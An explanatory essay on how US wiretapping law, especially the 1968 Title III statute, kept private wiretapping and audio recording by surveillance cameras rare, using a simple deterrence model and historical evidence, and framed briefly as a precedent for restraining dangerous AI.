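# When Law Has Durably Suppressed a Cheap and Widely Available Technology, and What That Implies for Dangerous AI

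## What it means for law to suppress a technology

Most technologies that stay rare are expensive, work badly, or lost out to something better. A few are cheap and useful but stay rare because the law forbids their use and most people comply. In the United States, the standard example is private wiretapping, or secretly listening to other people's telephone calls, and another is surveillance cameras that record sound. Privacy advocates cite both as evidence that a society can reject a technology it already has, and some writers on artificial intelligence hope the same might hold for AI systems capable of great harm.

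Most shop surveillance systems record no sound, although a microphone costs very little compared with the camera. In Language Log's *Light runners* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman noted that cameras were spreading through stores and offices, always without audio as far as he could tell. He thought the reason was mainly legal. Federal law forbids recording a conversation without a court order or the consent of at least one participant, and people generally read that rule as covering surveillance microphones even in public places. The rule does not cover silent video.

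Thirteen years later a row broke out over live microphones in the city hall of Green Bay, Wisconsin, and Stanley (2023), in *Firestorm Over Green Bay City Hall Surveillance Microphones*, took up the subject for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Stanley gave the same explanation for why so few cameras in American public spaces carry microphones, and cited an analyst at IPVM, a firm that researches surveillance equipment, who said that even the microphones installers do fit are rarely switched on. Home cameras are a different matter. Most Wi-Fi models come with a microphone and capture sound, according to SafeWise's *Do Security Cameras Have Audio, and is it Legal?*

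### The argument from precedent

Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, has done the most to turn this oddity into an argument. Hill's 2023 book *Your Face Belongs to Us* is about Clearview AI, a startup that copied billions of photographs from the internet so that its customers, mostly police forces, could identify a stranger from a picture. People often told Hill that privacy was finished and that nothing could stop such tools. In an interview with the same title as the book (Hendrix, 2023), Hill answered that Congress once passed laws against secretly recording conversations, which is why surveillance cameras across the United States record images but not speech. On an Electronic Frontier Foundation podcast, Cindy Cohn, who directs the digital-rights group, credited the book with the same point, and Hill replied, "Laws work is one of the themes of the book." At a talk covered in Harvard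 Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023), Hill concluded that new laws on face data should copy the wiretapping rules.

Hill and Stanley should not count as independent sources, because Hill credited the example to Stanley in an interview with The Verge. Liberman's post came much earlier, and readers who commented on it offered other explanations, including the need to save storage. A video system could save space by lowering the frame rate or by squeezing four cameras into one picture, and neither method leaves usable sound. Storage costs may once have mattered, but storage was already cheap in 2010 and has become cheaper since. According to Stanley, shop and street cameras were still mostly silent in 2023, which is hard to explain if cost was the obstacle.

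Another reader suggested, and Liberman agreed, that the law treats sound and pictures differently because of historical accident. Congress wrote the main statute in 1968, when hidden video was too rare to worry about, and nobody has since put together a coalition to extend the rule to pictures. This history is compatible with the legal explanation of the silence and if anything supports it, since Congress drew the line partly by chance and practice seems to have followed it.

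In The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid in Public"* (2023), Hill groups speed cameras with recording devices as technologies that society has held back, but the two are restrained in different ways. Cameras could ticket every speeding driver in the country, and Hill says they do not because hardly anyone wants to live that way. The governments that would buy the cameras answer to the drivers who would pay the fines. A shopkeeper who wants to use a recording device to hear what customers say about the prices is instead restrained by a rule made for other people's benefit.

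### Capability, suppression and residual use

A *capability* here means something that a person or firm can do with available technology, whether or not anyone does it. Recording every conversation in a shop is a capability. Identifying a stranger from a photograph was also a capability for some years before the public heard of it. Hill told The Verge that Google and Facebook had both built face search internally and declined to release it.

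*Suppression* means that law and norms keep a capability rare in practice, although it is affordable and would benefit its users. Every ban leaves some *residual use*, meaning unlawful use that continues despite it. Some other exceptions are not clearly unlawful, so they do not count as residual use. *Electronic Visual Surveillance and the Reasonable Expectation of Privacy* (Guirguis, 2004) reports that in 1996 Baltimore openly began running downtown police cameras that recorded sound as well as pictures. Stanley concedes that American courts have said little about microphones in public places, so the legality of some uses is unsettled.

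Suppression is *durable* if it lasts for decades, through changes in price and technology. Surviving those changes matters more than the length of time, because a ban that holds while the price falls a hundredfold has been tested much more than one that holds for thirty years while the equipment stays bulky and expensive.

Legal suppression is a narrower idea than two related ones. The first is technological restraint, which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) as a decision to hold off indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. He argues that in many historical cases observers wrongly thought development was inevitable. The second comes from AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because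 of harms that would have fallen on others. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, is a leading entry. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and names large countries and global organisations as the key actors. A handful of governments can refrain by deciding to, but the millions of people who own a microphone can't make that decision together, so a ban on cheap equipment has to work on each of them separately.

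### A model of the decision

Suppose that each of those people weighs gains against costs. A person uses the capability when

B > C + p × L + N

B is the gain from using the technology, measured against the best lawful alternative. C is the cost of the equipment and effort. L is the loss if the user is held liable or punished, with damages, fines and prison time all expressed in money, and p is the chance of that happening. N is the harm to the user's reputation and conscience. We call p × L the *expected liability*.

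The chance p has two parts. Someone must notice the breach and trace it to the person responsible, and then a court or a settlement must make that person pay. If the first happens in 60% of cases and the second in half of those, p is 30%.

The following figures are invented, and N is zero throughout the first two cases. A man stands to gain $5,000 by secretly recording a business rival. The equipment costs $200, and the law would make him pay $10,000. Without the law he would come out $4,800 ahead, so his expected liability has to exceed $4,800 to deter him, which means p has to exceed 48%. Few laws against secret conduct can achieve a p anywhere near that high, so a $10,000 penalty is a weak deterrent for one person with one good reason to eavesdrop.

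Suppose a firm records 1,000 customers, gains $50,000 in total, and could owe each customer $10,000, or $10 million in all. With the same $200 of equipment, its break-even chance of having to pay is $49,800 divided by $10 million, or about 0.5%, so a one-in-200 chance is enough to deter the firm from recording.

The firm is easier to deter than the man because it gains only $50 from each person it records and risks $10,000 on each, whereas the man gains $5,000 from his one victim. A firm that made $5,000 per customer would, like the man, have a threshold of about 50%, however many customers it had. The result also depends on all the customers being able to collect. If only one of the thousand sues, the firm loses at most $10,000 and keeps the rest of its $50,000, so no value of p deters it.

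Conscience and reputation can provide much of the deterrence. If the man's N is $3,000, because he would be ashamed or his clients would leave, the chance of being caught needs to exceed only 18%. If it is $4,800, no law is needed to deter him. N also varies a great deal between users, as face search shows. Google and Facebook had reputations to protect and, in Hill's telling, legal worries too, while Clearview was "a startup with nothing to lose and everything to gain". Low N and low L were enough for Clearview to go ahead, and Hill calls what it achieved an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one. A restraint that rests on N alone therefore lasts only until someone comes along who isn't held back by conscience or reputation.

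The model is crude in treating people as indifferent to risk. A company's lawyers may veto a plan that the model predicts would go ahead, and a desperate person may ignore odds that ought to stop anyone. People also act on their own estimate of p, which may be far from the true value.

### Telling suppression from ordinary non-use

In these terms, suppression has two conditions. B must exceed C for many people, so that they would use the capability if no law or custom discouraged it. And C + p × L + N must exceed B for most of them. If the first condition fails, the technology is rare for reasons other than the law. It may cost too much, as supersonic passenger travel did, or do nothing that anyone wants. Or a lawful alternative may do the job as well, which leaves B close to zero however impressive the technology is. Telegrams died out this way, without a ban.

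These explanations compete in many historical cases. Early electric cars had poor batteries, but they may also have lost to petrol cars because buyers found petrol engines more manly, as some accounts claim.

The best evidence comes from cases where the law varies and little else does. Hill's favourite example is Madison Square Garden, whose owner used face recognition at its New York venues to turn away lawyers from firms that were suing it. The company does not do this at its Chicago theatre, because a 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before using their face data. The owner and the available technology are the same in both cities, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the law. It is not perfect, since the company probably has more legal opponents in New York and so more to gain from turning them away there.

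Silent shop cameras do less well on this test than their fame suggests. Stanley, who regards them as a legal success, also doubts that a ceiling microphone adds much security, and reports that the microphones built into professional cameras are usually too poor for eavesdropping, so that a buyer has to pay for separate ones. Both points suggest that B is modest and C is more than the price of a chip. The security trade sees more value in sound: SecurityInformed describes audio as a way for operators to hear what is going on at a protected site during an alarm. Probably the law accounts for much of the silence and indifference for some of it. With wiretapping the demand is beyond doubt, because people paid for it. In New York in the 1950s, private detectives tapped more lines to catch cheating spouses than the police did to gather criminal evidence, according to the historian Brian Hochman,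 whose book *The Listeners* is the subject of The Nation's *What Was the Wiretap?*

### Why non-use is hard to measure

All of this assumes that someone knows how rare the capability is, but often nobody does. Successful wiretaps leave few records because their targets never discover them, so most of the evidence comes from failed ones. Hochman describes police forces before 1968 that had a "gentleman's agreement" with the local telephone company, which let officers tap lines without leaving a paper trail. After that year's federal law required warrants in most cases, the number of warrants grew fivefold. Some of that growth was new tapping, but some may have been existing tapping that police had begun to document, and the warrant figures don't distinguish the two.

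Prosecution counts have the same defect because they measure enforcement rather than conduct. A hundred prosecutions a year could come from 1,000 breaches with a one-in-ten chance of prosecution, under a ban that mostly works, or from 100,000 breaches with a one-in-a-thousand chance, under a ban that people mostly ignore. If there were no prosecutions, it could equally be that everyone obeyed the law or that every breach went undetected.

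Even fairly careless use of recording devices can go unremarked for a long time. WPR's *Lawsuit against Green Bay, mayor over audio recording devices* reports that the city put microphones in three city hall hallways beginning in late 2021 and was sued over them in February 2023. The plaintiffs, who included the Wisconsin State Senate, alleged that officials had told neither the public nor the city council, according to WPR's *Wisconsin state Senate sues Green Bay and its mayor*. City hall is a public building full of politicians and reporters, so a recorder hidden in a private office would presumably have gone unnoticed longer.

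Expert opinion fills some of the gap, though not reliably. Wisconsin Watch (2023) reports that an ACLU official in Washington had never heard of another city hall using audio surveillance. Stanley's post for the ACLU lists two similar installations, at the Nashville district attorney's office and the city clerk's office in East Providence, Rhode Island. Sources also disagree about how common the equipment is. Stanley says a minority of cameras on the professional market have built-in microphones, while SecurityInformed describes the feature as common.

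A claim that law has suppressed a technology is usually a claim about open and organised use, because outsiders can check that. They can see whether shops advertise recording, whether firms sell tapping services under their own names, and whether large companies build the practice into their business. They can mostly only guess at private use, such as a jealous husband making secret recordings with a hidden phone.

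### Where the law can act

The law can act on each term in the inequality. Most obviously, it can threaten users with a larger L or a higher p.

The law can also target the vendor, the firm that makes, sells or hosts the technology. There are far fewer vendors than users, and stopping one raises C for all of its customers at once. When the ACLU sued Clearview under the Illinois statute, the settlement barred the company from selling its database to private firms and individuals, which cut off amateur detectives across the country from that supplier. But PimEyes, a rival face search engine, was still open to anyone for about $30 a month when Hill demonstrated it at Harvard. A law can also work through vendors without stopping sales. NBC 26's *Company of microphones in Green Bay City Hall* reports that Louroe Electronics, which made the Green Bay microphones, packs a sticker with each unit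 telling the buyer that the law requires notice to the public.

A third approach is to reduce the reward, B. If a divorce court refuses to hear a secretly recorded tape, the tape is worth much less to the spouse who paid for it, even if nobody is caught making it.

Finally, law can regulate the design of the product. Cohn's example is Venmo, a payment app that published users' transactions and profile photographs by default. Clearview's founder wrote a program that visited the Venmo home page every few seconds and collected millions of faces, which would have been much harder if the default had been private. Design rules are easiest to write for a device with a single function. A camera maker can leave out the microphone without spoiling the camera, but a smartphone needs a microphone for calls, and that same microphone can record a stranger's conversation.

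## Wiretapping before and after 1968

The United States has banned wiretapping by federal law twice. The first ban, in 1934, had so little effect that private detectives went on advertising taps in the telephone directory. People who cite wiretapping as a success for the law usually mean the second, in 1968. The two bans are useful to compare because the basic method of tapping hardly changed between them. A pair of wires connected each telephone to the phone company's central office, passing through terminal boxes in basements, in hallways and on poles. A tapper had to find the right pair in a box and attach a listening device. Companies often ran the same pair through several boxes so that they could reassign it, as William Caming, a lawyer for the telephone company AT&T, explained in hearings printed as the House Judiciary Committee's *Wiretapping and Electronic Surveillance* (1974). This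 gave the tapper a choice of places to work.

Wiretapping is older than the telephone. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of Surveillance in America*, Hochman dates the earliest American statute against it to California in 1862. Two years later, a stockbroker became the first person convicted, for listening in on corporate telegraph lines and selling what he heard to traders. Private detectives and corporations did most of the tapping until the 1920s, when Prohibition agents began tapping bootleggers' lines. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), reasoning that agents who only listened had not physically searched anyone's house or office.

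### The 1934 ban

Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 provided that no person shall "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents. The Supreme Court twice held in the late 1930s that this covered wiretapping. The Department of Justice, which decided whom to prosecute, took the word "and" to mean that a listener broke the law only by also passing the conversation on to outsiders. Under that reading, an agent could tap a line for leads and an employer could listen to staff, as long as neither told an outsider. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee hearings recalled in 1974 that the Supreme Court had never ruled on this interpretation. The legal scholar Herman Schwartz writes that it made the statute largely ineffective. Federal and state officials and private parties tapped extensively, and prosecutors brought few cases.

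Hardly anyone outside the trade knew how extensive wiretapping was until Samuel Dash investigated it. Pennsylvania had no eavesdropping statute in 1956, and the state bar association's endowment wanted facts to put before lawmakers. It chose Dash, a former Philadelphia district attorney, and gave him a $50,000 grant. He recruited a small team that included a communications engineer and a legal historian, and they worked in twelve cities over sixteen months. Dash himself interviewed more than 300 people, including police officers, judges, telephone employees, private detectives and convicted criminals. Only a handful agreed to go on the record. The resulting book, *The Eavesdroppers* (1959), reports on nine of the cities.

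Dash found that only one person had stood trial in a federal court for wiretapping since 1934. In New York, where police could tap lawfully with a state court order, plainclothes officers were placing as many as 100 illegal taps a day. Illinois prohibited tapping, yet the Chicago police had a unit of more than 40 officers assigned only to wiretapping. California prohibited it too, and the Los Angeles police got around the law by hiring private tappers. More than 60 detectives in the Los Angeles area advertised the service in the yellow pages. Business executives told Dash that they tapped their own office lines when they suspected theft or feared a union. Some of the country's most skilled tappers were telephone linemen earning money on the side.

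Most of this came from eavesdroppers speaking anonymously about their own trade, and they may have boasted. Frank Hogan, the Manhattan district attorney, had offered Dash help but later complained that the book's picture of New York did not resemble the facts known to officials. Hogan had his own city's record to defend, though, and Dash had no obvious motive to exaggerate. Dash had testified to a House committee in 1955 against tighter national limits on police tapping, and he changed his mind while doing the research. Anyone could check the directory advertisements, and there is some independent evidence from New York. In the mid-1950s, investigators searching a Manhattan apartment found stolen equipment with direct lines into six telephone exchanges, according to the history website Bunk. The lines covered the East Side from 38th Street to 96th.

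### Why the ban failed

There was one trial in twenty-five years, so the chance of punishment was too small for the size of the penalty to matter much. Part of the difficulty was that wiretappers were hard to catch. A civilian wiretapper wrote in *Collier's* magazine in 1955, in an article reproduced by the Advanced Electronic Security Company, that he had been caught only once, by a bookmaker with long experience of police taps. People took him for a telephone repairman because he carried the same tools, and he sometimes made his connections up a pole while chatting with the policeman below. But detectives who advertised in the yellow pages were easy to find, and the people who could have enforced the law had reasons not to.

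Because of how the Justice Department read the word "and" in the statute, prosecutors had to prove two secret acts, that someone had listened to a call and that they had told someone else about it. State law did not help. At the start of the 1960s, 33 states prohibited wiretapping, six authorised police to do it in some circumstances, and eleven had no statute at all. The police were also unlikely to pursue private wiretappers vigorously, since they hired some of them and broke the same law themselves.

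The Supreme Court tried to clear up the conflict in 1957. New York police, suspecting two brothers named Benanti of dealing in drugs, had tapped the telephones of a Manhattan bar with a state judge's order. They overheard Salvatore Benanti talking about "eleven pieces", followed his brother's car, and found eleven five-gallon containers of untaxed alcohol. That was a federal offence, so the case went to a federal court. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, holding that the 1934 Act bound state police even when a state judge had authorised the tap. One New York judge stopped signing wiretap orders. Dash predicted that the ruling would change little, since state courts could still admit tapped conversations as evidence, and between 1957 and 1959 Maryland, Massachusetts, Nevada and Oregon passed laws allowing such evidence. Officers who testified under those laws were admitting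 a federal crime, but federal prosecutors showed little interest in charging them.

The *Benanti* ruling also had a gap, because it covered telephone interception but not hidden microphones, or bugs, which the transistor was then making small. The bugging business grew quickly as a result. A ban on one technique does little to reduce demand when another technique serves the same purpose.

The telephone companies could have done more than anyone else to stop wiretapping. They owned the boxes, employed the people who opened them, and had good reason to want customers to trust the line. But exposing taps would have shown the public how common they were, and Dash found companies deliberately under-reporting them. Fitsanakis (2022), reviewing Hochman's *The Listeners*, adds a political motive. AT&T justified its monopoly as a service to the nation, and helping officials with taps may have kept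 the government on its side. Officials could also bribe employees to tell them where a line ran. Caming told Congress in 1974 that the Bell System, AT&T's group of local companies, had refused wiretapping advertisements for more than three decades. That seems to conflict with what Dash read in the Los Angeles yellow pages.

### What Title III changed

In 1967 Senator Edward Long of Missouri introduced a bill to ban all wiretapping, and Attorney General Ramsey Clark testified for it. A presidential commission on law enforcement recommended instead that police be allowed to use electronic surveillance in ordinary criminal cases. That year the Supreme Court abandoned *Olmstead* and ruled, in *Katz v. United States*, that the Fourth Amendment protects what people reasonably expect to keep private. Congress settled the debate in 1968 with Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets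 Act, which outlawed private tapping and let police tap with a judge's approval.

Under section 605, a prosecutor had to show both interception and disclosure. Title III makes intercepting a conversation, disclosing it and using it separate crimes, a change that Caming particularly praised. It also covers spoken conversation picked up by a device, which closed the gap that the bugging trade had exploited. Recording with one participant's consent remains lawful.

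Title III discourages wiretapping in several ways. Violating it is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. By 2001 the maximum fine was $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). Victims can sue for damages and lawyers' fees, and possibly for punitive damages, so enforcement no longer depends entirely on prosecutors, who may have other priorities. Title III also bans the manufacture, sale and advertising of devices designed mainly for eavesdropping, which makes tapping more expensive and harder to arrange.

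Courts also may not admit an illegally intercepted conversation or evidence derived from it, which lowers the reward for tapping. The *Collier's* wiretapper describes a divorce case in which one side conceded that the recorded conversations had taken place, and the judge then found that both spouses had committed adultery. Since 1968, a lawyer who wants to use such a tape has had to explain where it came from, and lawyers involved in an illegal tap also risk professional discipline.

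A person on trial for illegal wiretapping could use the exclusion rule to keep the recordings out of evidence, even though they might be the best proof of the crime. President Carter (1979), in *Wiretapping and Electronic Surveillance Message to the Congress*, asked lawmakers to close that loophole.

The ban has an exception that lets only the police wiretap, with a judge's approval. A judge may approve a tap if there is probable cause to believe that it will produce evidence of a crime listed in the statute, relating to a particular person and a specific telephone. Officers must keep the interception of irrelevant conversation to a minimum, and the judge must normally notify the target within 90 days after the tap ends. In 1974 a senior FBI official said that before an application reached a judge, agents needed approval from a lawyer in the field office and a federal prosecutor, then from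 nine more offices and officials at headquarters, ending with the Director, and finally from an Assistant Attorney General. The resulting orders usually ran for 15 to 20 days.

The exclusion rule gave officials a strong reason to follow these steps, whereas before 1968 the New York police could place taps without an order and lose very little. When it emerged that Attorney General John Mitchell's executive assistant had approved wiretap requests that the statute reserved for more senior officials, the subcommittee's chairman warned that the error could compromise hundreds of organised crime prosecutions. Within weeks the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Giordano* that evidence obtained that way was inadmissible.

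### Did private tapping fall?

The 1968 statute required a review to begin after six years. A temporary federal body, usually known as the National Wiretap Commission, carried it out and published a report, *Electronic Surveillance* (1976), with 552 pages of *Staff studies and surveys* (1976). According to Carter's summary for Congress, the Commission found that Title III had reduced illegal interception by controlling the manufacture, sale and advertising of devices and imposing criminal penalties for their use. The Commission had staff, time and access, and its assessment is the most authoritative available, but it remains a judgement because nobody had measured illegal interception before 1968.

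AT&T supplied the closest thing to a measurement of wiretapping. Caming testified that from 1967 onward, employees of its 24 operating companies had found fewer than 21 wiretaps and bugs a month on their lines, including lawful ones. Americans had about 138 million telephones in 1973, so the company was finding roughly one device a year for every half a million telephones. Caming thought that Title III's criminal penalties, together with vigorous enforcement and the publicity it attracted, had contributed significantly to the low number.

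AT&T had an interest in reassuring its customers, and its count covers only the devices its employees happened to find. Caming conceded that a competent tap makes no noise. Most customers who complained of clicks and static turned out to have a faulty line. The taps employees found were therefore probably the clumsy ones, and if the *Collier's* writer's experience was at all typical, a professional could work for years without adding to the total. The count also starts eighteen months before Title III became law, so a single average for the whole period can't show a fall. The exhibits of a U.S. Senate hearing (1966) include an earlier list of taps reported by General Telephone, but that was a separate company, much smaller than the Bell System, so its list is a poor baseline for AT&T's.

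*Wiretapping*, a short reference article that Alfred de Grazia wrote in about 1978, states that telephone employees uncovered about 1,460 violations of the federal wiretap laws in the seven and a half years to June 1974 and reported them to the FBI, and that 2% of those cases led to arrest. It gives no source. The period begins in January 1967, as AT&T's count does, and 1,460 violations is about 16 a month, which is consistent with the company's total of fewer than 21 devices of all kinds a month. Both numbers very probably come from the Bell System's records. Caming testified in April 1974, two months before de Grazia's period ends, so de Grazia must have used a later tally, perhaps one the company prepared for the Commission.

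De Grazia drew the opposite conclusion from AT&T. He thought that wiretapping was still widespread and that the law ordinarily let the culprits go. Two per cent of 1,460 is about 29 arrests, or four a year. That is a large increase on one trial in a quarter of a century, but still very few. If telephone workers found one illegal tap in ten, which is a guess, the chance of arrest would be 0.2% for each tap, and a husband who tapped his wife's telephone would have little reason to fear arrest.

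The same odds are worse for a professional. A detective who placed fifty taps a year would face about a 10% risk of arrest each year. He would be risking his licence and livelihood for a fee, while the client got the benefit of the information. He would also have to tell strangers what he sold to find customers. On these assumptions, Title III would have eliminated much of the professional trade but had far less effect on people who tapped their own household's line.

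Carter's message fits that pattern. The only criminal charge available against amateurs was the felony, which was often too severe. Judges showed considerable distaste for such prosecutions, and some defendants went to trial only because they could not plead guilty to a lesser charge. Carter backed the Commission's proposal for a misdemeanour charge and civil penalties. A light penalty that judges impose routinely can deter more than a heavy one they dislike imposing.

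Detectives were still trying to advertise in 1974. The Bell companies published some 2,400 directories, and Caming called removing unacceptable copy "a never-ending task", since new advertisements appeared in every issue. Some offered only to find and remove bugs. Bell refused to print these too, reasoning that anyone who could find bugs could also plant them. Advertisers who had to disguise the service were still much less open than those who had shown men in headphones in the Los Angeles yellow pages.

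### Other reasons for a fall

Divorce law changed at about the same time. Tapping for hire was extremely common in New York, where adultery was the only ground for divorce until the state added others in 1967, so a spouse who wanted to leave needed proof of it. Hochman told Smithsonian Magazine that under the murky consent rules of the time, a husband could lawfully hire a specialist to tap his own telephone. California allowed divorce without proof of fault from 1970, and most other states followed over the next fifteen years. These reforms would have made a tape of an unfaithful spouse less useful even without a wiretapping statute.

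Divorce reform probably accounts for part of any decline, but in New York its effect can't be separated from that of Title III because the two came within a year of each other. In most other states, Title III came first. If divorce reform were the main cause, tapping should have stayed common wherever the old rules survived, but Caming gave Congress only a national average, which can't show whether it did. Divorce reform also has no bearing on corporate spying, which Dash thought was among the newest and most lucrative parts of the trade. And spouses still had some reasons to wiretap each other after the reforms, including jealousy and disputes over custody or money.

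Changes to the telephone network also made casual overhearing much harder. By 1974 customers dialled most calls themselves, without an operator on the line, and more than 88% had a line they did not share with neighbours. The companies filled most of their cables with gas, so that a cut in the sheath lowered the pressure and set off an alarm. This may have protected the cables, but a tapper who knew which terminal box to open could still tap a line. Caming admitted that some new devices could pick up a conversation without touching the wire.

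The larger technical change came after the break-up of the Bell System in the 1980s, when companies replaced analogue equipment with digital networks. Old tapping methods stopped working, in some cases almost overnight, as Fitsanakis recounts from Hochman's book. This happened too late to explain the decline that the Commission reported in 1976, but it may well explain why the private trade never came back. Police had trouble too, so in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which obliged telephone companies to design their networks so that agencies could still tap them. No one did the same for private detectives, so from then on the state had a technical advantage over them.

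The change in the telephone companies' conduct may matter as much as the change in their equipment. By 1974 the Bell companies sent every wiretap order to a security manager, who checked it before anyone provided help, and they refused to supply the police with company uniforms, trucks or identity cards. Employees who listened in or passed on customers' conversations could be fired, and some had been. It is hard to tell how much of this Title III caused. AT&T had supported a federal ban since at least 1966, when Senate hearings were embarrassing the industry, but the statute gave it a reason to turn officials away that it had lacked before.

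### The licence for the state

The 1934 Act applied to everyone, including the police, but in practice it restrained almost nobody. Title III allowed officials to tap only through a set procedure and made private tapping a felony. A New Republic review of Hochman's book stresses how far this legitimised police surveillance. Senator John McClellan, a segregationist who led the campaign for Title III, argued that it would let the police bug meetings of Black activists such as Stokely Carmichael. By the mid-1970s, 70% of Americans thought the police should be allowed to wiretap.

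The licence probably helped the private ban to last. Police who could obtain a lawful tap no longer needed freelance wiretappers, and had less reason to ignore the freelancers' other work. The most powerful group of users also lost its motive to lobby against the statute. Long's bill to ban all wiretapping would have made enemies of the agencies that had to enforce it, as section 605 had. This argument is an inference from incentives, and it does not show that the licence was harmless. "Suppression" also describes only what happened to private wiretapping after 1968, since the law allowed police to wiretap under licence.

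Official wiretapping grew unevenly after 1968. The FBI reported in 1974 that court-ordered surveillance had produced more than 1,100 convictions since 1969. Taps remained rare in the 1970s, when police used them mainly against gambling. Their number rose by 23% in 1982 and by 40% in 1984, as the Reagan administration pursued its campaign against drugs. In 1974, 22 states let their own courts authorise taps, and 44 do now.

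Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, 873 federal and 862 state, according to the latest figures in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. That was 24% fewer than in 2024 and 58% fewer than the 4,148 of 2015. Much of the drop from 2024 came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose total fell from 1,157 to 416 after it had cleared a backlog of cases the year before. Drugs were the most serious offence in 51% of applications. Even if the equipment is cheap, a lawful wiretap is expensive, at an average of $92,963 to install and monitor.

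Encryption has limited police in a way that Title III never did. State and federal officials encountered it in 525 of the 2025 wiretaps and could not decipher the messages in 486 of those, according to the U.S. Courts news release *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). The annual counts exclude interception for national security, which the FBI carried out for decades without warrants, as the Senate Church Committee's *Final Report* (1976) documented. Since 1978, a separate statute and a secret court have governed such interception.

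The counts also omit any tap that officers place without telling a judge. Even so, judges across the whole country now authorise fewer than five wiretaps a day, whereas Dash attributed 100 illegal ones to the New York police alone on their busiest days in the 1950s. Each tap now collects much more than one did then. In 2025 a single tap in a Massachusetts drug investigation collected 315,815 messages in 98 days.

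## Sound recording by cameras, phones and wearable devices

Title III restricts hidden microphones but not silent video, and on many modern cameras a shopkeeper can turn sound recording on or off in the settings. Because the device is otherwise the same, camera sound is the closest thing available to a controlled test of whether a legal rule can keep a cheap capability rare. The comparison is imperfect because sound and video are not equally useful to a shop.

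### Which conversations the law protects

Title III protects "oral communications", meaning words spoken by someone who expects that nobody is intercepting them, in circumstances that justify the expectation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice manual for federal prosecutors, the legislative history suggests that this expectation is normally justified at home or in an office, but not in a jail cell or an open field. A trespasser's expectation isn't justified either.

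Much everyday speech falls between those examples. Guirguis considered two people talking on a park bench. He argued that the Constitution protects them from a sensitive police microphone, since they might never have had the conversation with an officer standing close enough to hear. He thought a visible microphone no more sensitive than a human ear was different, and compared it to a 1974 case in which the court admitted evidence from an agent who stood four feet from a woman at a public telephone and heard her give out betting information. Guirguis was writing about police, but Title III's definition also depends on what a speaker can reasonably expect.

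A customer who argues loudly at a shop's till has little claim to privacy, but a couple murmuring in an aisle about what they can afford probably has some. A ceiling microphone can't separate the two, so a shop that records everything is likely to record some protected speech.

Under the federal one-party rule, the participant who consents may be the person making the recording. *A Primer on Privacy, Consent, and US Recording Laws*, by BrickHouse Security, a retailer of hidden cameras, gives the example of a pen with a camera inside. Someone who wears the pen during a conversation gives the one consent that federal law requires. If the owner leaves the pen on a desk and walks out, nobody in the room has consented, and the sound recording is illegal.

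Some states are stricter and require everyone's consent. SafeWise lists twelve of them, including California, Florida, Illinois and New Hampshire. Published lists differ, partly because some states have one rule for telephone calls and another for conversations in person.

Whether a state requires consent from one party or all parties matters very little for a microphone in a shop ceiling, though it matters a great deal for a phone in someone's pocket. The shopkeeper takes no part in a conversation between two customers, so he needs consent from at least one of them in every state. He can get it by telling people that he is recording. BrickHouse advises business customers to put the camera in plain view and post clear signs about sound recording at the entrance, or have everyone who enters sign a waiver. Any shop can therefore record openly within the law, but open recording is less useful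 to the shop than secret recording would be, because customers who have read the sign will watch what they say and some will complain.

### One camera, two legal regimes

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Koyomejian* (1992) shows how sharply the law separates sound from pictures. In September 1988 the federal government asked to watch and listen inside Ropex, a Los Angeles gold and jewellery business it suspected of laundering drug money. It supported both requests with the same 77-page affidavit, but applied under Title III for the hidden microphones and under ordinary search-warrant rules for the silent cameras. The film showed nine of the defendants receiving, counting and packing large amounts of cash.

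The trial judge threw out the film, ruling that federal law prohibited silent video surveillance. Eleven appeals judges reheard the case and reversed him. Title III regulates the interception of communications, and they held that a camera without a microphone intercepts none. They quoted a 1986 Senate report that had considered almost the same situation. According to the report, if officers install their own camera at a meeting, filming the picture is not an interception, but picking up the sound is.

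Congress had regulated both sound and video in foreign intelligence work, but only sound in domestic investigations. The judges admitted that this was lopsided but declined to fill the gap, remarking that "Congress is not required to think like a lawyer". Police still need a warrant to film where people reasonably expect privacy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Video Surveillance* lists six federal appeals courts that apply some of the stricter wiretap standards to such warrants, including a 30-day limit. Those constitutional rules bind only the government, so a private firm that films its customers faces little legal risk outside places such as changing rooms.

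Thompson (2025), in *Accountability for Domestic Silent Video Surveillance and Future Technologies*, calls visual monitoring more intrusive than audio monitoring and argues that Congress probably left it out of the statute by oversight. If she is right, the statute restricts the milder intrusion, which makes its effect on practice easier to separate from the effect of people's distaste for being recorded. Her view is evidence against the explanation that cameras are silent because people mind being overheard more than being seen and the law merely follows their feelings, though lawyers' opinions are only weak evidence of what shoppers feel.

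### Sound off by default

Camera makers have built the legal distinction into their products. Most of the cameras described in Verkada's *Camera Audio*, a help page from a maker of business security systems, have a microphone that stays off until an administrator enables it. Cisco Meraki's *Audio Recording* warns that some jurisdictions regulate or prohibit sound recording, and makes the camera's operator responsible for obeying the law. Samsara, which also sells workplace cameras, requires customers to enable sound on each camera separately and tells them they may need their employees' consent first. BrickHouse removes sound recording from its hidden cameras and sells covert audio devices only to police, citing Title III's ban on devices designed mainly for secret interception.

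A business that already owns a Verkada camera with a microphone can start recording sound with a few clicks. The model's cost term, C, is then close to zero, so cost can't explain why those cameras don't record sound. Low value might, since built-in microphones tend to pick up speech poorly. SecurityInfoWatch's *Integrator FAQ* (2025), whose author runs a company that sells microphones, explains that cameras usually hang in corners, where the walls create echoes and the people speaking are far away. A separate microphone adds some expense, but the benefits can be considerable. Samsara tells employers that recorded sound can help settle disputes, investigate harassment claims, avoid the cost of wrongful-dismissal suits and reduce insurance premiums.

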